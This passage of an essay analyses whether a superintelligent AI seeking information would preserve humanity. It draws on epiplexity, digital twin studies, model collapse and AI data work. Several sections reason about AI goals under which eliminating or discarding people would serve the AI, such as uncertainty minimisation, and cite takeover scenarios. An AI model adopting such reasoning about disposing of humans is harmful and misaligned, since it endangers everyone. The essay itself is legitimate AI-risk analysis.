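Predictive information assumes that the observer makes the best possible predictions. A real observer may lack the computing power to find them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes this limit into account. They consider every program that can predict the data within a given computing budget, and choose the one that minimises

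length of the program + average length of the data when encoded with its help.

The length of the chosen program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that this observer can extract. The length of the encoded data measures what still looks like noise to the observer.

A fair coin has almost no epiplexity because a very short program describes it as well as any program can. The same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the seed and predict the rest of the string, but without that power the string is as uninformative as tosses of a fair coin.

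One rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a model on the data and add up how far its prediction error, or loss, is above its final value at each step. This resembles adding up the gains in Bialek and colleagues' learning curve, but for an observer with limited computing power. Finzi and colleagues used a more rigorous method to compare web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, even though the images contained the most information in total. More than 99 per cent of that information was noise, such as exact pixel values.

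They also trained language models on the output of cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a simple rule. Under rule 15 the models soon learned to predict the outcome, so the output had little epiplexity. Under rule 30 they made no progress, although the rule is just as short. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly and extracted a lot of structure. A source can therefore look like noise to one observer and be entirely predictable to another that knows the rule and has enough computing power to apply it.

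More computing power usually reveals more structure, and recent loss figures from AI companies fit this pattern. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the core of modern AI training as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He reports the loss of OpenAI's models on the same sample of the company's own code, which was kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time. These improvements combine the effects of computing power, training data and better methods. Even so, a model from 2026 could predict some structure in the code that was effectively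 noise to a model from 2023.

A stronger observer can also find less structure. With a limited computing budget, the best models of rule 54 learned about the shapes that move across the row and what happens when they collide. As the budget grew, they learned more of these regularities and epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain budget, working through the automaton's steps one at a time became the better method, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the model had learned the simple rule itself and no longer needed the shapes. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare with natural data, because simulating the world from basic physics would take far more computing power than any realistic observer could have.

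An agent that has stopped learning from a source may only have reached the limit of its present abilities. It then has a reason to keep the raw data, since a more capable successor could find new structure in them. This is a reason to keep the source itself only if the successor would need observations that the agent didn't make.

### Four claims about diminishing returns

People who say a source has diminishing returns may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

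Diminishing marginal information value may mean that the gain per observation falls. If the source's statistics stay fixed and the agent measures its gain in predictive information, the average gain per observation can fall or stay level but can't rise. An observation's value to a decision-maker can rise, however, and so can the gain from an open-ended source, which keeps producing new things to learn.

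The argument for discarding a source needs a stronger claim, that the gain falls steeply. Doubling the number of observations halves the gain from a source with a fixed number of parameters, but reduces it by only 29 per cent under a square-root law. At the rate Cagnetta and colleagues measured in Wikipedia articles, doubling the context reduces the gain by only 17 per cent. Suppose an agent keeps a source until it would learn less than some minimum from the next observation. If keeping the source comes to take fewer resources and the agent lowers that minimum to a tenth of what it was, it will watch the fixed-parameter source for ten times as long and the square-root source for a hundred times as long.

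The gain from studying a source can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. The family with the apple tree can learn from a single harvest which years bring heavy crops, and further harvests add nothing to that knowledge. But an agent estimating the bias of a bent coin always has a little more to learn from another toss.

The total an agent can learn from a source may be limited or unlimited, even if each observation adds less than the one before. If successive observations are worth 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the total never exceeds 2, although the gain never reaches zero. If they are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no limit. The 100-parameter source behaves like the second series. An agent can learn any amount from it, given enough time, but would need a trillion observations to double what it had learned from the first million.

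## Information about the source and information about other things

Predictive information is about a source's own future data. If an agent discards the source, there will be no such data, so being able to predict them is useless. It therefore matters what the agent wants the information for, which the first premise of the argument leaves open.

The family with the old apple tree know that its lowest branch is rotten and that it drops fruit on the path in September. They also know that apples in that soil crop heavily every second year. If they cut the tree down, they will no longer need to know about the branch or the fruit on the path, but knowing the cropping pattern will still help them plan the next field.

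### Questions that disappear with the source

An AI that shares a planet with people has many uses for facts about them. Suppose people cause it losses of 10 units a year, and studying them lets it avoid 8. The studies are then worth 8 units a year, but the AI still loses 2, and it would lose nothing if there were no people. Information about how to manage a source can therefore be very valuable to an agent that has to live with the source, but still give it no reason to keep the source. The exception is information that makes it easier to learn other things. For example, the family can use the flowering date to decide when to check for frost damage.

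Mowshowitz raises a related problem when he asks whose understanding of the universe is the goal. If it is humans' understanding, humans have to exist, but if any mind will do, they don't. He points out that Musk's question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". He adds that people would not want most of the other ways to make the universe easier to understand.

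Eliminating people would serve an AI that wants to have no open questions, but not one that wants to learn. Suppose an AI has 100 bits of uncertainty about humanity's future, and a century of watching would remove 60 of them. An AI that wants as little uncertainty as possible would prefer to eliminate people, because that leaves no uncertainty while watching leaves 40 bits. An AI that wants to learn as much as possible would prefer to watch, because it would gain 60 bits that way and almost nothing by eliminating people. A developer could describe either goal as "understanding the universe".

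An AI that wants information only to make better choices has neither goal. It might want to know where humanity is going because people could get in its way, and it would stop wanting to know once they no longer could.

### People as evidence about aliens

Facts about people can stay useful after people are gone if they bear on something else. In the 2012 LessWrong discussion about whether AIs will need humans, one commenter argued that many superintelligences would preserve their history and study their origins intensely to work out what kinds of aliens they might meet. On this view, humans would survive as objects of study. The commenter thought this applied even to an AI that wanted only to make as many gold atoms as possible, but did not claim it for every superintelligence, or even for 99 per cent of those likely to be built.

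Another participant agreed about the motive but expected it to take up only a tiny part of an interstellar civilisation's resources. As an AI put more resources into modelling aliens, it would get fewer insights per unit, and especially few it could act on. The motive also wouldn't protect anyone's quality of life, because an AI could study brains in vats or simulated people living short, miserable historical lives.

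In a further reply, a commenter asked why any of this would lead an AI to keep people alive for long, since one generation, which is almost no time to an AI, seemed likely to provide more than enough data. The original commenter estimated closer to billions of years, arguing that aliens might be a mortal threat and that humans are a rich source of evidence about them that would be difficult to exhaust. The next objection was that even if humans were an inexhaustible source, keeping them would have to be a better use of resources, at the margin, than anything else the AI could think of.

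The commenter answered that history can't be replaced once it is lost, and that early wars might destroy it before anyone had backed it up properly, although this seemed unlikely. That answer weakens the case for keeping people alive, because it implies that a proper backup would be enough.

Nobody in the exchange estimated how much people could reveal about aliens. That depends partly on how much evolved civilisations differ from one another. Suppose an AI wants to know how warlike a typical civilisation is. Its initial uncertainty has a variance of 1, and individual civilisations also vary around the typical level with a variance of 1. Humanity is only one civilisation, with one ancestry and one home planet, and its peculiarities affect everything the AI learns from studying it. Even if the AI learned exactly how warlike humanity is, its variance for the typical level would only fall from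 1 to 0.5.

If the AI has already measured humanity with an error variance of 0.1, its uncertainty about the typical civilisation is down to 0.52. The AI may still have a great deal to learn about people, but all further study of them can remove only another 0.02 of that uncertainty, so it would learn little more about aliens. A much less precise measurement of a second, independently evolved civilisation, with an error variance of 0.5, would remove 0.14.

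One generation might still be too short. An AI might want to know how civilisations behave ten thousand years after building their first cities, and humanity has not yet reached that age. But a humanity observed by a superintelligence might no longer be a good example of a civilisation that developed by itself.

The AI would probably have plenty of time. In *How Far To Grabby Aliens?*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a median estimate of roughly half a billion years before our descendants, if they survive, meet fast-expanding aliens. An AI that accepted this estimate could study people for a million years and still have 99.8 per cent of the wait ahead of it. It would have no reason to hurry, but it could also finish a very long study and discard people well before any aliens appeared.

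The AI might also keep information it had no use for, in order to trade it. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, a recent essay about artificial superintelligence, suggests that humanity's evolutionary and cultural history could be unique data that future observers would value, but concedes that it is unclear when humanity would exhaust its value to the AI. The essay's main argument, which premise 1 excludes, is that sparing humanity would show other civilisations that the AI was trustworthy. For trade, a record might serve just as well as humanity itself. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a scenario in which distant aliens buy a copy of an AI's record of Earth and use it to run digital copies of people.

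### Other sources of the same information

Two sources *overlap* if learning from one leaves less to learn from the other. A participant in the 2012 discussion listed several sources of evidence about aliens that might overlap with human history. An AI could study other AIs, which would exist anyway. It could create life forms to test particular hypotheses, instead of passively analysing what happened to humans. It could also study other animals, or raise a few humans and experiment on them. The original commenter replied that an AI would probably preserve a good part of the ecosystem for such reasons, but that studying only non-human life would leave out some of the most interesting parts of the AI's own origins.

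Variety alone doesn't make designed minds good evidence about aliens. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence that wanted diverse advice could design minds that were far more diverse than humans and needed fewer resources to run. Such minds would show an AI what can be built, but it would also want to know what natural selection tends to produce. It could let artificial creatures evolve, but would then need some way to check that their world resembled a real one. Existing AIs have a different limitation, because they learned largely from human writing and may share human peculiarities.

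A more recent essay, *AI Needs Us?*, prompted a similar exchange. It argues that an AI trying to maximise its knowledge would have to preserve humanity because no model of people can be complete. One reply was that this "proves too much", because the only way to learn more digits of pi is to keep computing them, so the same AI would have to turn people into computers for calculating pi. The essay's author answered that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things. The next reply was that things an AI creates specifically to be interesting will be better than anything that merely happens to exist, for any purpose that "doesn't end up referencing humanity or the past".

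Only people and traces of them can provide information about people. But an AI that wants information for practical reasons would have little use for facts about people once there were none. Facts about evolved minds in general would still be useful to it, but people are easier to replace as a source of those facts, because the AI might be able to get them elsewhere.

Overlap also makes it risky to judge sources one at a time. Suppose the family could learn exactly the same facts about the soil, worth 1 in total, from either their own apple tree or their neighbour's. Each tree then adds nothing if they can watch the other. Someone who owned both trees and noticed that each was redundant might cut both down and lose all of that information. The owner should cut down one, then reassess the other's value.

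Now suppose the trees are much more informative together than separately. The family want to know how their soil affects a tree's crop, and their uncertainty about this has a variance of 1. The weather also affects the crop, with a variance of 100, so one year's crop from their own tree reduces their expected squared error by only about 0.01. The neighbour's tree has the same weather but grows in soil whose effect they already know. From its crop alone, they can learn about the weather but not about their own soil. With both crops, they can subtract the effect of the weather and find the effect of their soil exactly.

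| What the family can watch | Value if the trees teach the same facts | Value if they must compare the trees |
|---|---|---|
| Their own tree | 1 | 0.01 |
| The neighbour's tree | 1 | 0 |
| Both trees | 1 | 1 |

If keeping each tree cost 0.1, an owner who valued each one as if the other did not exist would keep both in the first case, even though one is enough. The same owner would discard both in the second case, where both are needed.

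Information about people probably overlaps with information about other minds in some respects and becomes more useful through comparison in others. An AI might learn from monkeys much of what it could learn from people about eyesight. But to find out which human traits evolution tends to produce anywhere, and which are accidents of life on Earth, it would need to compare people with minds that evolved somewhere else. The original commenter in the 2012 discussion conceded that human history would become less important once an AI met advanced aliens. Its importance could rise at first, however, because the AI would have something to compare it with. If the AI's records of people covered the right traits, it could make the comparison without any living people.

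### Information as a means and as an end

An agent that wants information only as a means does not need to know in advance how the information will be useful. If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* gives the example of a person who investigates an odd patch of ground out of curiosity and finds buried treasure. An AI without curiosity could notice that such investigations sometimes turn up something useful and adopt a policy of making them. It might always look into a strange squawking noise, but look into discoloured ground only when that took little effort. Such an AI could keep studying people without any particular use for the results, as long as it expected useful surprises often enough to justify the effort.

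*If Anyone Builds It* imagines a superintelligence that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, weighted by tastiness, and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It spends a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, never the same one twice. When the expected improvement from another recipe becomes infinitesimal, it turns all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and never experiments again. It can stop because a recipe's tastiness stays the same once the AI has learned it; if the tastiness could change, the AI would have a reason to keep tasting.

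An agent that wants information for its own sake would never make that switch, because it wants the galaxies for learning. The stakes of a decision also don't limit how much it can gain from a source. If the predictive information in people keeps growing as a power law, the agent could keep learning from them forever. But it would still turn to something else if it could learn more there with the same resources.

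Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has long worked on artificial curiosity, expects this to happen. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* he wrote that some AIs would remain fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that they would lose interest once they did, as anybody does, and would then find others of their own kind the most interesting sources of information. If Anyone Builds It's *Taking the AI’s Perspective* reports that Schmidhuber has also argued that AI will by default be protective of humans. If that protection depends on the fascination, it would end when the fascination does. Even then, the AIs might leave people alone, unless they had another use for the resources that people take up.

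The argument for discarding people is weakest when applied to an AI that wants to know about humanity in particular, whether or not that knowledge is useful. Studying aliens or designed minds can't satisfy that interest. Studying records of people might, but only if the AI didn't care what people would do next.

Musk's plan needs an AI that is interested in humanity's future for its own sake, which is a much more specific requirement than curiosity. An AI without that interest would have little reason to acquire it. If Anyone Builds It illustrates the general point with an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. This AI could correctly predict that it would enjoy being a mind that pursued happiness, but it would still refuse to become one because it would then make fewer cubes.

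## People as a source: what samples and records already capture

How long people would stay worth studying depends partly on how much a limited sample already reveals about them. Researchers can now test this on a small scale by giving a model a record of what someone has said or done, then checking how well it predicts what that person says or does next.

### Two hours with each of a thousand people

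*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues. The participants then filled in surveys, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate each person, the researchers gave a language model the transcript of that person's interview and instructed it to answer as that person would.

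The first version of the study became known for finding that its simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is not a raw rate of agreement. In a 2026 revision that uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations matched 69.4 per cent of the answers and people matched 79.5 per cent of their own, so the equivalent ratio is 87 per cent. But always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3 per cent, or 75 per cent on the same scale, so most of the score comes from what people have in common.

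| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched (%) |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3 |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4 |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1 |
| The whole interview | 69.4 |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3 |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5 |

The returns from a longer interview fell quickly. A fifth of the transcript, equivalent to 24 minutes of talk, raised accuracy about 8 percentage points above guessing the most common answer, and the other 96 minutes added only 2 more. Combining survey answers with the whole interview added another 3, so the researchers learned more by asking in a different way than they would have by talking for longer. A short summary of each interview was nearly as accurate as the transcript, at 68.7 per cent.

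The remaining gap is only partly noise. People's agreement with themselves is a useful benchmark, but a good enough model could beat it. Suppose someone would answer yes to a question eight times out of ten and no the other two. Two of their answers will agree 68 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80 per cent. Park and colleagues closed part of the gap by training a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions. Given both the interview and the survey answers, it matched 75.2 per cent of responses.

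The simulations did much worse at predicting economic games, in which people decided how much money to share or whether to trust a partner. Simulations given both interviews and surveys were no more accurate than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. People's choices were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two occasions, so there was something stable to learn that two hours of talking about their lives didn't reveal. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, since people may not accurately describe how they act when money is at stake.

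The simulated effects in the five experiments were also larger than the real ones, by a median factor of 4.9, though they were mostly in the right order. An AI that had discarded people and ran its experiments on simulations like these would often know which treatment had the larger effect but not how large that effect was.

### Questions that nobody had asked before

A *digital twin* of a person is a model that uses their data to answer new questions as they would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created twins by giving a language model all of each person's existing answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. Then 1,784 of these people and their twins took part in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods.

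The full twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. The full twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. The correlation between their answers and the real ones averaged 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for the demographic twins, but both correlations are low.

The twins weren't a very good guide to the average person either. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer to a question was about as far off as the average from ten real people. An AI with a new question could therefore learn more about the average answer by asking a couple of dozen people than by consulting hundreds of these twins. This is a reason to keep people, though not many, and each question would need them only once.

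The twins could have done badly because they lacked information, or because people answer partly at random. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated these explanations using 49 questions that 2,057 people had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They took the difference between each person's answer and the average answer to that question, and checked how much of it persisted:

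- 38.8 per cent of the variance in these differences was noise, which changed from one occasion to the other.
- 6.4 per cent came from a stable tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people across all the questions.
- 54.8 per cent was stable but specific to the question. Someone might trust doctors more than most people do, for example, but trust banks less.

The language model recovered only about a tenth of the question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent, so most of what the model missed was real structure rather than noise.

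Some of that structure was already in the records. A standard regression, trained on other participants' answers to the target questions, explained about 15 per cent of the variance from the records. The language model used the same records without that training and explained about 5 per cent. Even the regression captured only a quarter of the stable variance. The rest may have been in the records in a form that neither method could use, or it may not have been there. The language model did far better on questions about support for government policies than on the others, which suggests that a record helps mainly with questions close to those it already covers.

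That would also explain why Park and colleagues got better results. In the interviews, their participants answered about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Newer models alone don't seem to close the gap, since Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better on Peng's studies than the older GPT-4.1. Training on more people didn't help with new questions either. One model trained on 170 social science experiments accounted for 7.6 per cent of the individual differences in those experiments but only 0.7 per cent in 40 others, where a model without the training accounted for 1.8 per cent.

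More data per person would therefore help, but mostly by answering individual questions. Most of the new answers would be separate facts, as in the Santa Fe process, and would do little to help an AI learn general principles.

### A little data from a lot of people

Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, learned from more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, rather than from a long record of each person. It predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), it predicts people who weren't in its training data better than earlier models did, and generalises to new tasks and domains.

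Centaur's results are compatible with those for digital twins. Its experiments mostly bring out regularities that many people share, such as how they respond to rewards, whereas a twin has to predict how one person differs from the rest, often on a question unrelated to anything in the record. An AI would be likely to learn shared regularities from a sample, and Centaur's results suggest that a sample of 60,000 people contains many of them.

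Critics dispute how much Centaur reveals about the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines its performance on a task in which people make two choices in a row and can either plan ahead or repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of planning and repetition but has no explicit mechanism for planning. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not they came from humans.

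This criticism would hardly matter to an AI that only wanted to predict choices. But an AI that wanted to understand how people think might find that ten million choices fit several explanations. It would then need new experiments designed to tell those explanations apart, unless the existing records happened to include such experiments.

### Predicting what happens to people

Survey answers and laboratory choices may be easier to predict than how people's lives turn out. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data from American children's births to age nine to try to predict six outcomes for the children and their families at age 15. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

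One outcome was the child's average school grade. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and could learn from 2,121 children whose later grades they knew. The best model explained 19 per cent of the variance in other children's grades. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the model didn't do better (*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, 2023).

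They divide the average squared error into two parts. Let X be everything in a child's record, Y the child's actual grade and f(X) the model's prediction. Let m(X) be the true average grade of all children who have that same record. Then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²].

The first term on the right is *irreducible error*, which remains because children with identical records get different grades. The second is *learning error*, which arises because the model hasn't found the right average grade for each kind of record. Data on more children can reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Recording more about each child can reduce irreducible error, but it may increase learning error because fewer children then have similar records.

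"Irreducible" here means irreducible given that record. A boy whom the researchers call Charles was doing well at an online school until he moved his lessons to the basement, where he played video games. The model predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75 for that term. His mother then stopped the basement lessons, and his grades recovered. No record made when he was nine could have included this, but anyone watching the family could have seen it. A girl called Lola did much better than the model predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour and several relatives looked after her. A fuller survey could have recorded some of that help in time for the prediction.

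The Challenge therefore doesn't show that lives are inherently unpredictable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the same point and argues for the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data researchers typically have are likely to be poor.

Newer studies have tried many more outcomes and much larger samples. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, returned to the Fragile Families data and trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. For the median outcome, the chosen models explained 3 per cent of the variance. They usually improved very little on a model with only one piece of information about the family. Height was among the most predictable outcomes, but a model that used only the child's sex and height ranking at age nine did almost as well as the best model. The models used standard statistical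 methods, so a more advanced system might find more, but the easily learned structure in these records seems quite simple.

A Dutch contest came closer to separating missing information from chance. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers tried to predict which people aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. They trained some models on government registers covering about 4 million people, and others on a detailed survey with known outcomes for only 987 people. The organisers scored the models using F1, which is 1 only if a model identifies everyone who will have a child and nobody who won't.

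The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which made them easier to predict, but the register model did no better when both made predictions for the same people. The survey's main advantage was a question about whether and when people intended to have children. A model given only the answer to that question scored 0.64. Training the register model on millions of people instead of about a thousand raised its score only from 0.50 to 0.59, and most of that gain came from the first 100,000.

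Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score any model could reach. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance. Chance decided how soon a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy succeeded and whether contraception failed. Even a model given everything except these chance outcomes would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey sample. Some of the gap between 0.76 and that ceiling probably comes from missing information or weak methods, and some may come from chance events the simulation left out, such as meeting a partner or losing a job.

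An AI could not reduce error due to chance by watching people for longer. But error due to missing information would give it more reason to keep people, since it could ask them better questions. The Dutch results suggest that one well-chosen question can be more informative than millions of extra records, so an AI could sample a huge population and still miss something easy to learn. Once it had asked enough people that question, the gains would start to fall again.

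### A program that stopped needing human games

AI developers provide another kind of evidence, because they use records of people to build systems that do human tasks. DeepMind's early versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned from the games of strong human players. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it beat the strongest earlier version by 89 games to 11.

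Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse. Human games still contained information about people that self-play couldn't replace, even though they were no longer necessary for training a program to win at Go.

AlphaGo Zero could do this because the rules of Go determine who has won, so the program could test which strategies worked without human feedback. Programming is partly similar, since automated tests can often check whether code works. Most human activities have no such test. A model can't learn whether people would find its essays convincing just by writing more of them.

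### Training models on their own output

*Model collapse* is a decline in quality that can happen when models learn from other models' output without an outside check. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024 by training a series of language models, each on text the previous one had generated. The later models produced repetitive and sometimes nonsensical text. Quality declined much less when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in every round.

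When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose an expression makes up one in a thousand items in the original data, and a model generates a thousand items with the right frequencies. The expression has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing. If it doesn't appear, a model that learns only from those items will never produce it, and neither will any of its successors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same process for unusual events and linguistic nuances, in which each generation loses a little more until the models converge on repetitive output.

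Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that quality stopped declining when they changed one feature of the procedure. They kept the original human data and added each new batch of synthetic data to it, instead of replacing the old data in each generation.

In a simple case, a model estimates an average from a fixed number of human reports, and the variance of its error is 1. It then generates the same number of synthetic reports, scattered around its estimate just as the human reports were scattered around the true average.

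1. If the next model sees only the synthetic reports, it inherits the first model's error and adds an independent one of the same size. The error variance is now 2. After k generations it is k.
2. If every model keeps all the earlier data, the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the data in generation k. Its own sampling error is therefore divided by k, which divides the variance it adds by k².
3. The error variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k². However many generations there are, this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

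Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the same factor limits the error in linear regression. The table also includes a model that gets a fresh batch of human reports in each generation.

| Generation | Synthetic data replace the old data | Synthetic data join the old data | New human data join the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

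The models avoided collapse because the original human data was retained, and people didn't have to produce more. This supports premise 3, at least for a target that stays the same.

The last column, however, shows that the record couldn't bring the error below 1. Only new human data did, because the synthetic data contained no information about people that the first batch lacked. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that researchers define collapse in various ways, and counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard the models that kept the old data also collapse, since after 100 generations their error variance is 163 times what new human data would have achieved. Whether that matters depends on how much an agent would gain from reducing an error that was already small after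 the first batch.

Later work supports keeping real data but suggests that not just any amount is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that stable training requires a high enough share of real data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) finds that synthetic data can strengthen the skills a model already has while weakening those it has barely learned, a loss that an average score can hide. An AI that relied on a record of people might similarly stay accurate about common behaviour but become less accurate about rare behaviour, unless it went back to the original record.

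### What AI developers still pay people for

AI developers already have an enormous record of human writing, yet they still pay people to produce more data. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on these workers, describes how chatbots trained on people's ratings learned to sound clever without becoming reliable enough for much professional work. Programming was an exception because code can be tested automatically. For tasks such as financial analysis or advertising copy, it reports, AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed standards for good work.

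A worker whom the report calls Katya took a job with the company Mercor after AI automated much of her work in content marketing. She joined a project in which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, ideal answers to them, and long lists of criteria for judging other answers. About 30,000 professionals work through Mercor's platform each week.

Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys that rate in October 2026. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which compares advertised rates, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, advertised rates ranged from $24 an hour on the worst-paying platform to $300 on the best-paying. Park and colleagues paid their participants $60 in total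 for a two-hour interview and the first round of surveys and experiments.

These rates are evidence that some new human data still have considerable marginal value. A developer would pay an attorney $400 an hour only if it expected to learn something useful. But the rate also reflects what attorneys can earn elsewhere, so it doesn't directly measure how much information they provide. Developers pay mostly for particular kinds of expert judgement, and demand for any one kind can end abruptly. Katya's project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor later told the workers it was cancelled. The client may have had enough data of that kind, or it may have changed its plans.

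What developers buy from people today is a poor guide to what a far more capable system would need from them, because much of it is information about how to serve humans. For example, a civil rights attorney can teach a model which arguments are likely to persuade a court, but an AI that had discarded humanity would not need that knowledge because there would be no courts.

Other kinds of human data may lose their value because AI gets better at producing substitutes. Human games were useful for training AlphaGo in 2016, but a year later AlphaGo Zero did better without them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Alexander describes asking GPT about a subject and getting a link to one of his own blog posts. He considers such posts useful to AI for now, but expects AI to be able to review and summarise the evidence just as well within a few years. If AI could do the same in law or medicine,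 developers would have less need to pay experts for their judgement, although they might still need evidence that only patients or court cases could provide.

A more capable system might also extract more from its existing records, as the regression did from the survey answers in Ahn and colleagues' study. That would reduce its need for new data at first. But it could also find gaps in those records that today's developers don't know about, and generate questions nobody has asked. If the predictive information in human language and behaviour keeps growing as a power law, there could be a great many such questions. Developers in 2026 pay for answers that improve their next model, so their spending doesn't measure how much those other questions would be worth.

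## Ecosystems as a source: species, compounds and genomes

An ecosystem seems harder to exhaust than a person's opinions, because it contains so many different things. Naturalists have catalogued those things for centuries, so we can measure how often they still find something new, though it is harder to measure how much each new find teaches them.

### How often the next find is new

Suppose the family with the old apple tree set a moth trap in the orchard and plot the number of species caught against the number of moths caught. The resulting *species accumulation curve* climbs steeply at first, when almost every moth belongs to a new species, and flattens as the same species keep coming back. Its slope at any point is the chance that the next moth will belong to a new species.

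The family can estimate this chance without knowing how many species there are. They can use the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next individual belongs to a new species ≈ species seen exactly once / individuals seen.

If a family has caught 10,000 moths, and 50 species have turned up only once, the chance that the next moth belongs to a species new to them is about 50/10,000, or 0.5 per cent. Suppose the moths arrived in random order, so that any of the 10,000 was equally likely to come last. The last moth was new to the family only if its species appears just once in their notebook, which is true of 50 of the 10,000. The chance that the last moth was new is therefore 0.5 per cent, and the chance for the next one is almost the same.

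The rarer the missing species are, the more slowly the chance then falls. The family could equally have got their 50 single catches in an orchard with 50 missing species, each making up one in 10,000 moths, or in one with 5,000 missing species, each making up one in a million.

| Further moths caught | Chance the next is new, 50 species missing | New species found | Chance the next is new, 5,000 species missing | New species found |
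|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.18% | 32 | 0.495% | 50 |
| 100,000 | 0.00002% | 50 | 0.45% | 476 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 50 | 0.18% | 3,161 |

If 50 moderately rare species remain uncaught, the family would find them all with about ten times more trapping. But if 5,000 very rare species remain, the family would still be finding new ones at more than a third of the present rate after catching another million moths.

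They could tell whether 50 or 5,000 species were missing by counting the species they had caught exactly twice, typically about 25 in the first case and one or none in the second. The statistician Anne Chao used this count to estimate the minimum number of missing species as the square of the number caught once divided by double the number caught twice. With 50 species caught once and 25 caught twice, the estimate is 50²/(2 × 25), or 50.

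These estimates apply only to moths that this trap could catch in this orchard at this time of year. If the family moved the trap to a marsh, the curve would start climbing again. The list of species can also change because living things evolve, as bacteria in one laboratory experiment have been doing since 1988.

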